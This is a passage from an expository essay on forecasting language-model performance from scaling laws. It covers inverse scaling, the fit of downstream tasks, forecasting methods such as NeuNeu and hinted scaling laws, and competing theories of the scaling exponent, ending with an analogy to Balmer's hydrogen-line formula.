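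The *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes a graph showing that GPT-4 does well on Hindsight Neglect. McKenzie and colleagues note that OpenAI may have tested a version with further training on human feedback, so scale alone might not explain the improvement. GPT-4 failed on some of the contest's other examples. For example, it corrected a spelling mistake in a sentence it was asked to copy.

Trends can also reverse in the other direction. On a task that tests whether models obey instructions hidden in their input, performance improved with scale and then got worse.

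Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models ignore it and do the real task. This explanation is plausible, though they call it speculative. But they proposed it after the curves were known, and they don't say how large a model must be before it ignores the distractor. Without that number, the explanation is compatible with a curve that falls, one that has not yet turned and one that rises from the start.

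Meehl thought predicting only a direction was too easy. Here, researchers who extrapolated from the smaller models would have got even the direction wrong, and on some tasks they would have got it wrong twice.

On several U-shaped tasks, performance recovered at PaLM's scale, but the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. The contest's results also can't be used to estimate how common inverse scaling is, because the entrants were looking for it. More recent work finds it in ordinary tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found inverse scaling on 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%) from five benchmarks. Such problems can go unnoticed because the average over a whole benchmark still rises. Among models that process both images and text, *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found 13 kinds of task, including solving jigsaws and comparing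 several views of a scene, on which larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones in at least three of four model families.

### How often a simple law fits

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at how often task scores follow a simple curve. They used the results of Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks in 2024. Gadre and colleagues had proposed a formula of the form

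score = a × e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss and a, b and c are constants fitted for each task. The score is then a straight line when plotted against e^(cL), which makes it easy to extrapolate.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed such a line closely. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups, in which the score fell with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly along an S-shaped curve. Many of the tasks were well-known benchmarks.

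The 39% describes one set of models and is not a general success rate. If all of those models are guessing on a task, it will show no trend, even if larger models would improve. The paper compares two studies' results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues because the models covered only a narrow range of losses. The trend was easier to see in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range.

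The same comparison also shows that small changes to a test may disrupt a clean trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a simple line in Magnusson and colleagues' results but changed direction in those of the earlier study. The two studies used different architectures and prompts, and the earlier one gave the models fewer answer options. Lourie and colleagues excluded another test because the software had marked the answers against a faulty key.

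The text used to measure the loss also matters. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the web collection RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4, another web collection, when the loss was measured on C4. The order reversed when the loss was measured on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

Loss predicts task scores much better when the training data is fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data to the same loss had about the same abilities, even across different sizes, architectures and tokenizers. If a task has a regular trend at all, a forecaster can therefore rely on the link between loss and score within one training recipe, but cannot assume it holds for a recipe with different data.

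### Why wrong options matter

Multiple-choice scores are even harder to predict from loss, because the loss on a question depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while the grade also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones.

Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the only wrong option 0.01, with the rest going to other tokens. It chooses correctly and scores 1. A larger model gives the correct option 0.04 and the wrong one 0.05. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, at 3.22 nats instead of 3.91, but it chooses the wrong option and scores 0.

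In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how scoring affects predictability in five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly a model's score correlated with its training compute at each step between the raw probabilities and the final grade. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability of the correct answer. The share fell to 40% when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, and fell further when they converted the result to right or wrong.

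The errors don't cancel when researchers average over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the grade, depending on whether either option was nearly as probable as the correct one. Researchers therefore can't predict the average grade well from the average probability of the wrong options.

The Brier score smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 study, but it doesn't solve this problem either. It still depends on the wrong answer options, so it cannot restore the correlation with compute that was lost by including them.

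Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability a model will assign to every wrong option on every question. This has some basis, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether such forecasts would be accurate enough to predict task scores.

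### Forecasting the score through the loss

Despite these problems, researchers have found ways to forecast some scores, most commonly in two steps. They predict the large model's loss from its compute, then convert that loss into a score using a second curve fitted to smaller models. Gadre and colleagues used the general pretraining loss. They found individual tasks hard to predict, but averages over dozens of tasks followed a clearer trend. Meta instead used the loss on the task itself for Llama 3, as did the OLMo developers for their scaling ladder.

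The second curve is often S-shaped, because a score starts at chance and levels off near its maximum. Where it is steep, small errors in the loss become large errors in the score. Suppose a score rises from 25% to 100% along the curve

score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − L₀)))

where L₀ is the loss at the midpoint. Near the midpoint, the error of 0.024 nats from the developer's example changes the score by 4.5 percentage points.

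Predictions of task scores from loss have errors even when the loss is known exactly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to 66 tasks and used them to predict each new model's scores from its true loss. The average error was 3.56 percentage points. The error was about four times as large for unfamiliar model families as for familiar training runs repeated with a new random seed. This agrees with the finding that the link between loss and score holds best within one training recipe.

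The two-step method also needs some smaller models that already score above chance, because the second curve can't be fitted without them. All the smaller Delphi models were near chance, so Will Held fitted the second curve to models from other developers, according to *Hinted Scaling Laws*. This makes a forecast possible, but it assumes that models with the same loss have the same ability even if they were trained on different data.

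In 2025 Krajewski and colleagues proposed leaving out the loss and fitting a power law directly to the logarithm of accuracy, for models with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. The ten-digit example suggests why this might work. Its −ln(score) equals 10ℓ, so if the loss per digit falls as a power of compute, the negative logarithm of the score does too. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's coding problems has the same form. The direct method avoids the errors of an intermediate step, but it applies only to models with that ratio, and it too needs models that score above chance. Models that guess among four options have −ln(score) = 1.39 at every scale, so a law fitted to them would predict no improvement from more compute.

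### Forecasts from the start of a run

Hu and colleagues replaced the fitted formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu. They trained it on 144 training runs of language models, with scores on 66 tasks at many points during each run. NeuNeu predicts a new model's scores for the last 80% of its training from its scores during the first 20% and the probabilities that model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens.

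Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curves. The table shows the error on four benchmarks, in percentage points, and the error from always predicting the earlier models' average score.

| Benchmark | Average of earlier models | S-shaped curve, given the true loss | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
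| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, NeuNeu removes nearly all the error. On BoolQ, it is only slightly better than predicting the average. A low error on MMLU is less impressive because even predicting the average is off by only 3.9 points.

The comparison between NeuNeu and the S-shaped curves is uneven, because the curves used the true loss but none of the new model's early scores. When Hu and colleagues removed the token probabilities from NeuNeu's input and left only the scores, it kept about 90% of its advantage. Access to early scores does not produce that advantage by itself, however, since another network, trained to extrapolate learning curves in general, also received them and did only about as well as the S-shaped curves.

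NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true scores, so they were only slightly too narrow. It worked for some models much larger than those in its training data, and for tasks not in that data. But it cannot make a forecast until a fifth of the run is over, so it extrapolates to at most five times the compute already used. A developer can therefore use it to help decide whether to stop a run, but not whether to start one. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, not on tasks where the model writes a full answer.

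### Forecasts from easier versions of a test

*Hinted Scaling Laws* addresses the harder case, in which all the small models score near zero. The researchers make the test easier until the small models can do some of it. They may show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger teacher model influences the choice of each token.

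Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and more help has much the same effect as more compute. The researchers therefore fit one S-shaped curve to both:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is compute, H is the amount of help, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constants A and B are the upper and lower limits of the curve, and F is the score from guessing alone. Above that floor, one unit of help has the same effect on the score as β₂/β₁ units of log compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

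They tried this on the Delphi models with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every model below 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest, at 10²³, scored 25.9%. Using the teacher method and only models with up to 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's total, the hinted law forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models missed by 13 points, and adding models with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

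The methods without a teacher also did well in other model families. An ordinary curve fitted to only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score close to 100% on a mathematics competition for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. Hinting gave the better forecast for the largest model in 17 of 19 such comparisons.

These were held-out tests, however, and the researchers could compare several kinds of hint and choose a formula after seeing the data. The Delphi forecast also depended on repeated runs. The teacher method's average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points with several random seeds at most compute budgets, but 10.2 points with only the original seed at each budget. On Delphi, hiding words gave forecasts that were too low, and showing the first part of the solution gave forecasts that were too high. Averaging the two methods did better than either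 because their errors partly cancelled, but the errors may not cancel for another task.

Hinting also requires a worked solution, and the teacher method requires a model that is already much better at the task. Both are easy to find for school mathematics. For a problem that no person or model has solved, neither is available, and the forecaster must again extrapolate from scores of zero.

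## Theories that predict the exponent

The exponent in every forecast so far came from earlier training runs. A theory that derived the exponent from something other than the loss would be riskier, because nobody could adjust the exponent to fit the runs. In Meehl's terms, it would predict a value and not just the form of the function.

Three theories have predicted numerical values of the exponent for language models. In the first, the exponent depends on the number of dimensions in the data. The second derives it from the statistics of text. The third attributes it to the network itself and implies that it is the same for every text.

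### Dividing up the data manifold

A photograph may have thousands of pixels, but nearly all combinations of pixel values look like noise. Real data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. As a network processes an input, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue that the activations for real data lie on a surface, the data manifold, whose number of dimensions d is much smaller than the length of the lists. (Jared Kaplan also led the work on the 2020 scaling law.)

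They picture the network as dividing this surface into small cells of side s and using a simple approximation within each. A d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 contains s^(−d) such cells. Each cell needs its own parameters, so

N ∝ s^(−d), which means s ∝ N^(−1/d)

Many networks compute functions made of straight pieces. If the true function is smooth, a straight piece of length s departs from it by an amount proportional to s². The reducible loss grows as the square of that error, so

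L − E ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

The exponent for parameters is therefore 4/d. With eight dimensions, the exponent is 0.5, and halving the side of the cells takes 2⁸, or 256, times as many parameters. With 50 dimensions, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as many. This would explain why scaling curves stay smooth over so many orders of magnitude, since even a huge increase in parameters makes the cells only slightly smaller.

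The argument assumes that the function has no special structure. If the function is simpler, the loss can fall faster, so the theory predicts only that the exponent is at least 4/d.

To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan had to measure d without using the loss. For each point on the surface, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In theory, the median of these ratios is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.04 for 20.

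The theory did well in controlled experiments. Sharma and Kaplan created "teacher" networks with random parameters and between 2 and 19 inputs, then trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. Four divided by the exponent was almost equal to d. They then added the outputs of a teacher with three inputs to those of a teacher with six others. The measured dimension was about the sum of the two teachers' dimensions, but the teacher with more dimensions set the exponent on its own, as the theory predicted, because a student can learn the two parts separately. When they replaced the squared error with the error raised to a power p, the exponent was close to the predicted 2p/d. Results from simple classifiers of small photographs also agreed with the theory.

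The researchers ended each fit where the points formed the straightest line, and they vetted the teachers for the combined test. But these choices could hardly have produced all of the agreement.

For language, Sharma and Kaplan used the exponent of 0.076 from the 2020 scaling law. The precise version of the theory then predicts a d of 4/0.076, or about 53. They measured a d of at least 90 in the final layer of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, which would imply an exponent of at most 0.044, so the precise version failed. The weaker inequality held, but it rules out very little because it permits any exponent above 0.044. Sharma and Kaplan write that equality would have been more exciting and that they do not know why it failed. One possible reason is that transformers may mix several manifolds together.

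The activations of the first attention layer had a dimension of roughly 50 to 80, which matches 53. Sharma and Kaplan did not count this match as support for the theory, because an early layer does not capture what matters for predicting the next token. They also measured each layer separately, so one could easily match by luck.

The mismatch is probably worse than it looks. The method for measuring d is fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates d above that. The exponent of 0.076 also describes the raw loss, while the derivation concerns the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues later found an exponent of about 0.34 for the reducible loss, which makes 4/exponent about 12, less than a seventh of the measured dimension. Text may not have a single dimension either, since the measured d was only about 7 for tokens from one continuous passage.

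### Longer context from more data

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data when neither model size nor compute is the limit. A model trained on little text can learn only how nearby tokens are related. More text lets it also detect the weaker relations between tokens further apart, and using this longer context lowers its loss.

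The theory uses two properties of text. One is Hₙ, the lowest average loss that any model could reach if it saw only the previous n tokens. Hₙ falls towards a floor as n grows:

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The other is the strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart. To measure it, Cagnetta and colleagues counted how often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance and subtracted how often it would occur by chance. They took the strongest pattern in the resulting table (its largest singular value) and found that it weakens with distance:

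correlation ∝ n^(−β)

These γ and β describe the text and are unrelated to the constants with the same names in earlier formulas.

Counts from D tokens have a random error proportional to 1/√D. A model can therefore detect a correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than about D^(−1/2). The furthest useful distance, or horizon, is

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, its loss is about equal to H at that distance. Substituting n* into the formula for Hₙ gives

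L − H∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β is 0.88, so ten times as much text extends the horizon by a factor of 3.7. γ is 0.325, so the longer horizon removes 35% of the reducible loss, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues also tested the theory on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
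|---|---|---|
| γ, from the decay of entropy | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, from the decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured on the five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured on all the datasets listed | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 datasets) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 datasets) |

These predictions were risky. Hestness and colleagues had measured data exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. If that range is the Spielraum, the TinyStories prediction has an intolerance of 0.91.

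The theory also predicts that learning curves for different context lengths will coincide if the loss at context length n is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2β). The curves for GPT-2-style models did coincide, and the match became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its margin of error. But for a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, the curves matched best with a β of about 0.65, which would make the predicted exponent 0.25, although the measured exponent was still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

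### Are there really no free parameters?

Cagnetta and colleagues say that their formula has no free parameters. This is true in the sense that they did not adjust γ or β to match the curve of loss against data, but they had to make several choices to measure them.

Nobody can calculate Hₙ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore trained models on their largest datasets and measured how the loss fell as the models saw more context. Their prediction of how loss falls with more data depends partly on this measurement of how a trained model's loss falls with more context. This is not circular, because the two curves could have been unrelated. Different kinds of model, including one that works by counting sequences of tokens, also gave similar results. But a developer could not use this method to find the exponent before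 training any models.

They also chose the range of distances for each fit. For TinyStories, they estimated γ from contexts of 1 to 16 tokens and β from distances of up to 200. For WikiText, they estimated γ from only three points, because the loss at longer contexts had not yet settled, and β from six distances of up to 32 tokens, because the correlations decay at a different rate beyond that. That range for β is sensible if the model's horizon lies within it, as they argue, but a different one would have changed the prediction. The WikiText prediction also has a large uncertainty. Two standard errors either side of it span 0.09 to 0.19, which includes the value predicted for TinyStories.

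The measured exponent also depends on which datasets are included. On TinyStories, the midpoint of the measured interval falls from 0.186 with five datasets to 0.162 with twelve. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the prediction to fail once the horizon approaches the model's maximum context length. But the measured intervals for TinyStories and WikiText overlap when all the datasets are included, so the evidence that the two texts have different exponents comes from the smaller datasets.

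The theory assumes that models learn to use the context within their horizon faster than the horizon grows. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens, where the loss fell faster than the overall exponent implies. In their tests the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, and the GPT-2-style models had at most 600 million parameters. Large commercial models can process more than 100,000 tokens at once.

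Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, object that this analysis ignores the irreducible loss. As a result, 0.185 and 0.141 may be too low as exponents for the reducible loss. The objection doesn't undermine the agreement between prediction and measurement, because if the loss equals the entropy at the model's horizon, ignoring the irreducible loss lowers γ and the measured exponent in about the same proportion.

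### One third for every text

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of the network fix the exponents, while the data and the details of the architecture change only the constants in front. They borrow the term universality from physics, where very different materials can share the same exponents near a phase transition. Their formula is

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + E

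Here m is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token, and ℓ is its number of layers. The training time τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, so a step with half the learning rate counts half as much.

The time term comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

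probability of token i = e^(yᵢ) / Σ e^(yⱼ)

where yᵢ is the score of token i. Often only a few tokens are plausible, so the model has to concentrate the probability on them, which requires widely spread scores. Let g be the spread. In a simple one-layer model, training first finds roughly the right ranking of the tokens and then mostly increases g.

If one token is clearly ahead, a large g makes the loss almost zero. Most of the remaining loss comes from near-ties, where the top two scores are close. As g grows, it separates more of these pairs, and the share that remain close falls as 1/g. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/g, and its slope to −1/g². Training changes g in proportion to the slope:

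dg/dτ ∝ 1/g², so g ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

The gains shrink because the loss becomes less sensitive to g as g increases. The result holds only while g is large but still far below the spread that would reproduce the correct probabilities. The loss does not follow this law for data with many plausible outcomes or near the end of learning. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) independently derives the same exponent for a simple classifier, accounting for the random noise in its training.

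Liu and Gore convert training time into data by assuming that the model reads each token once and that learning-rate schedules are comparable. τ is then roughly proportional to D, so the data exponent is also 1/3.

The width term comes from superposition. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the resulting interference adds a loss proportional to 1/m. For depth, Liu and Gore suppose that the layers make similar corrections with independent errors. Averaging ℓ such errors leaves a squared error proportional to 1/ℓ. But the theory also allows 1/ℓ³ if each layer carries out one small step of a smooth process. Measurements on language models favoured 1/ℓ, so observation helped to choose the depth exponent.

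A Transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³, and both terms fall as N^(−1/3). With C = 6ND, the best N and D each grow as C^(1/2), as Hoffmann and colleagues found, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

### How well one third fits

Liu and Gore point out that both published data exponents for the Chinchilla runs, 0.28 and the corrected 0.37, are close to 1/3. However, only the corrected figure should count as evidence, and the exponent may vary considerably with model size. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6.

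Liu and Gore mostly fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and fitted only the other constants. They also repeated some fits with free exponents:

| | Predicted | Chinchilla runs | Farseer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.333 | Fitted as width and depth | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Exponent for width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | Cannot be separated from depth |
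| Exponent for depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | Cannot be separated from width |
| Runs left out | | 10 of 245 | 80 of 404 |

The data exponents agree well with the prediction. The parameter exponent for Farseer is about three standard errors below the predicted 1/3, which matters in a long extrapolation. Increasing the number of parameters a thousandfold shrinks the parameter term to 12.6% of its original value if the exponent is 0.30, compared with 10% if it is 1/3.

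Excluding runs also weakens the test. Liu and Gore left out the ten Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, because they expect the law to hold only for large, well-trained models. When they fitted the width and depth terms to Pythia, they also excluded the two smallest of its eight models. For Chinchilla and Farseer, they fixed the exponents, tried several cutoffs, and chose the one that gave the smallest uncertainty in the fitted constants. This method tends to keep the runs that suit those exponents. The fits with free exponents used the same runs, so they are not an independent check. A stricter test would set in advance how much training a run needs for the theory to apply.

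Pythia provides another test of the time exponent because its developers published copies of each model from many stages of training. Liu and Gore fitted the exponent freely for four of the models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

Researchers have changed their explanation for the exponent. Liu and colleagues first attributed it to the softmax that produces the next-token probabilities. But in Pythia, the spread of the output scores stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues suggested that the model was at that point correcting the direction of its parameters instead of their size. Seven months later, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore proposed that the main cause is in attention, the mechanism that decides how much each earlier token influences the current one. Attention also uses softmax, and the scores in some of its parts were still growing with an exponent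 near 1/3.

Changing a theory's explanation while keeping its predicted number can protect it from refutation, but this new explanation passed a test it could have failed. The researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters to copy another model's output scores directly, without the final softmax. If that softmax had been the only cause of the 1/3 exponent, the loss should have fallen much faster. Instead, the later part of the loss curve still had an exponent close to 1/3, and the attention scores kept growing.

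### Does a power law need power-law data?

Many theories derive the power law in the loss from a power law in the data. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model, in which a network has to learn many separate skills, or quanta, and learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−ν), and the network must meet a skill a fixed number of times to learn it. After D tokens, it has learned about D^(1/ν) skills. The ones it has not learned account for a share of the text proportional to

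D^(−(1 − 1/ν))

The exponent is 0.17 if ν is 1.2 and 0.5 if ν is 2. The data would therefore determine the exponent, but to predict it, someone would have to identify the skills and count how often text requires them.

Barkeshli and colleagues showed that loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't contain one. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, then produced sequences by moving from point to point along randomly chosen links. Neither the network nor the sequences contained a power law. The loss of small Transformers trained to predict the next point still followed a power law with a floor, which fitted much better than an exponential curve.

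They then trained Transformers on increasingly realistic text. The simplest text matched real text only in how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurred. Small language models with one or two layers generated the intermediate texts.

| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random network | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text with realistic token pairs only | 0.98 | 0.55 |
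| Text from a one-layer model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

Of existing experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing whether changing the data changes the exponent. The parameter exponent falls by about half when the data changes from token pairs to real text, while the data exponent hardly changes. The data exponent is clearly higher for walks on a random network.

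None of the exponents in the table is close to 1/3. Supporters of universality could reply that two-layer models with a context of 50 tokens are too small, or that text with only realistic token pairs is too unpredictable for their theory (its estimated floor is 5.4 nats, compared with 3.2 for real text). But the results contradict the claim that the exponents are the same for every network and dataset.

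The data alone do not determine the exponent. When Barkeshli and colleagues used a more standard way of setting the initial parameters and learning rates, with a longer context and larger batches, the parameter exponent for real text fell from about 0.5 to 0.35. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise warns that exponents are not necessarily properties of the data, because they can depend on how the network learns and how researchers prepare the data.

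### Does changing the data change the exponent?

Cagnetta and colleagues predict different exponents for different texts, whereas Liu and Gore predict the same exponent for all of them. Neither group has tested its prediction well on real text. Cagnetta and colleagues compared only two collections, whose measured exponents overlap when all the datasets are included. Liu and Gore compared three families of models that differ in many ways besides their data.

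The two theories also describe different conditions:

| | Cagnetta and colleagues | Liu and Gore |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the loss | The amount of text | The amount of training |
| Runs compared | Separate models, each tuned for one dataset size | Stages of one run, or runs that read new text at every step |
| Role of context | The useful context grows with the data | None |
| Floor | Ignored when fitting the curves | Fitted with the other constants |

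Liu and Gore suggest that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 belong to early training, when the model's probabilities are still spread widely and the data matter more. Later, softmax becomes the bottleneck and the exponent rises to 1/3. But a term with a smaller exponent shrinks more slowly, so if both processes add to the loss, the one with the exponent of 0.185 should dominate late in training, not early.

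Their suggestion could still work if the horizon stops growing. Once it reaches the model's maximum context length, more data cannot extend it. The loss from missing context then becomes part of the floor, and the remaining loss may fall with a different exponent. If so, a model with a longer context should keep the smaller exponent up to larger amounts of data.

Another possibility is that the exponent is 1/3 in both cases and leaving out the loss floor makes it look smaller. If the reducible share of the loss were 55% on TinyStories and 42% on WikiText, an exponent of 1/3 would appear as about 0.18 and 0.14. The slope of the raw loss should then flatten as the dataset grows. It does on TinyStories, but on WikiText it steepens slightly.

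Kühn and colleagues show how both theories could be partly right. In their classifier, correlations in the data lengthened the early phase of training but did not change the later exponent. When they combined many tasks with frequencies proportional to k^(−ν), the error fell with an exponent of 1/3 or 1 − 1/ν, whichever was smaller. The data therefore set the exponent when ν is below 1.5, and the network sets it when ν is higher.

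Artificial languages would make a cleaner test than real text. Researchers can already build hierarchical languages in which they set γ and β separately. They could train the same model with the same settings on one language with γ/(2β) = 0.15 and another with γ/(2β) = 0.50. Each language should leave only a few plausible next tokens, so that the universality theory applies. The context should be much longer than the horizon, and the model should read each token only once. It would also help if the researchers could calculate each language's floor, so that they wouldn't need to fit it together with the exponent.

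| If this is true | Exponent for the first language | Exponent for the second language |
|---|---|---|
| The data set the exponent | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| The network sets the exponent | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both limit the loss, and the slower process dominates | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The test needs the second language because results from the first alone can't distinguish a theory in which only the data matter from one in which both processes matter. Using several random seeds and publishing the prediction would make the test more severe.

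A simpler test of the proposed mechanisms would be to train one model for a single pass over a large collection of text and another for two passes over half of that text, with the same number of steps and the same learning rates. Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps limits the loss more than the amount of new text does, so the two losses should be nearly equal if the text is varied enough. According to Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, repeating a text reveals no new correlations, so the model with less text should have a shorter horizon and a higher loss.

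## Whether the successes support a theory or a fitted curve

None of the theories that derive an exponent played any part in the forecasts for GPT-4 and Delphi. OpenAI and Marin fitted curves to their smaller runs and extended them. Meehl had wanted the number, or at least the shape of the curve, to come from a theory, and this affects what a correct forecast confirms. The argument runs as follows:

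1. A risky prediction that comes true supports the assumptions from which the forecaster derived it.
2. Most scaling forecasts assume only that the small runs had certain losses and that one formula describes both the small runs and the large one.
3. The derivation uses no claim about why the formula holds.
4. A correct forecast therefore supports the claim that the regularity continues, but not any explanation of it.

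The second premise has exceptions. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated an exponent from the statistics of text, so its agreement with the measured exponent supports their account of how models use context. The conclusion still holds for explanations that don't predict an exponent. Researchers who attribute the power law to the data manifold or softmax expect it to continue, but so do those who disagree with them. They all have to take the constants from the small runs and will forecast much the same loss, so an accurate forecast can't favour one explanation over another.

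*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats scaling laws as significant because they have held over many orders of magnitude. It adds that existing theory often cannot predict when a network will generalize or remain reliable.

### Balmer's hydrogen lines

It would be a mistake to conclude that a fitted curve cannot face a severe test. Excited hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, called lines, and by 1885 the physicist Anders Ångström had measured four of them very precisely. Johann Balmer, a schoolteacher in Basel, noticed that the four wavelengths were 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of 364.56 nanometres. If one writes 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32, the numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is smaller by 4. The formula is therefore

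wavelength = 364.56 × m²/(m² − 4)

where m is a whole number above 2. It has one fitted constant, and its largest error on the four lines was one part in 40,000.

For m = 7 the formula gives a fifth line at 396.97 nanometres. Balmer knew of no such line, and thought that either the temperature was wrong for producing it or the formula did not hold generally. His colleague Eduard Hagenbach then told him that Hermann Vogel and William Huggins had already measured this line and several others.

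| m | Formula, in nanometres | Huggins | Vogel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 396.97 | | 396.9 |
| 8 | 388.86 | 388.75 | 388.7 |
| 9 | 383.50 | 383.4 | 383.4 |
| 10 | 379.75 | 379.5 | 379.5 |
| 11 | 377.02 | 376.75 | 376.9 |

The largest error is 0.07%. A cubic curve has four constants, so it can pass through Ångström's four points exactly, but it puts the fifth line at 324.5 nanometres and the seventh at a negative wavelength. A close fit to the first four lines therefore did not guarantee a good forecast.

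Balmer then listed wavelengths up to the fifteenth line and wrote that only observation could decide whether they were right. He also suggested replacing the 4 in his formula with the square of another whole number, which gives further series of lines that nobody had seen. Physicists began to find one of these series, in the infrared, around 1908. Yet nobody could say why the formula worked. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johann Jakob Balmer* (2008), investigators had expected simple ratios like those of musical notes and were bewildered.

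The explanation came 28 years after the formula. Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies and emits light when it drops from one to another. For frequencies, the constant in Balmer's formula then becomes

2π²me⁴/h³

where m is now the electron's mass, e its charge and h Planck's constant, all known from other experiments. Bohr calculated 3.1 × 10¹⁵, while the lines themselves gave 3.290 × 10¹⁵. An error of 6% is enormous beside Balmer's, although the uncertainty in e, m and h could account for it. But it was much better evidence about the atom, because Bohr had not taken the number from the spectrum.

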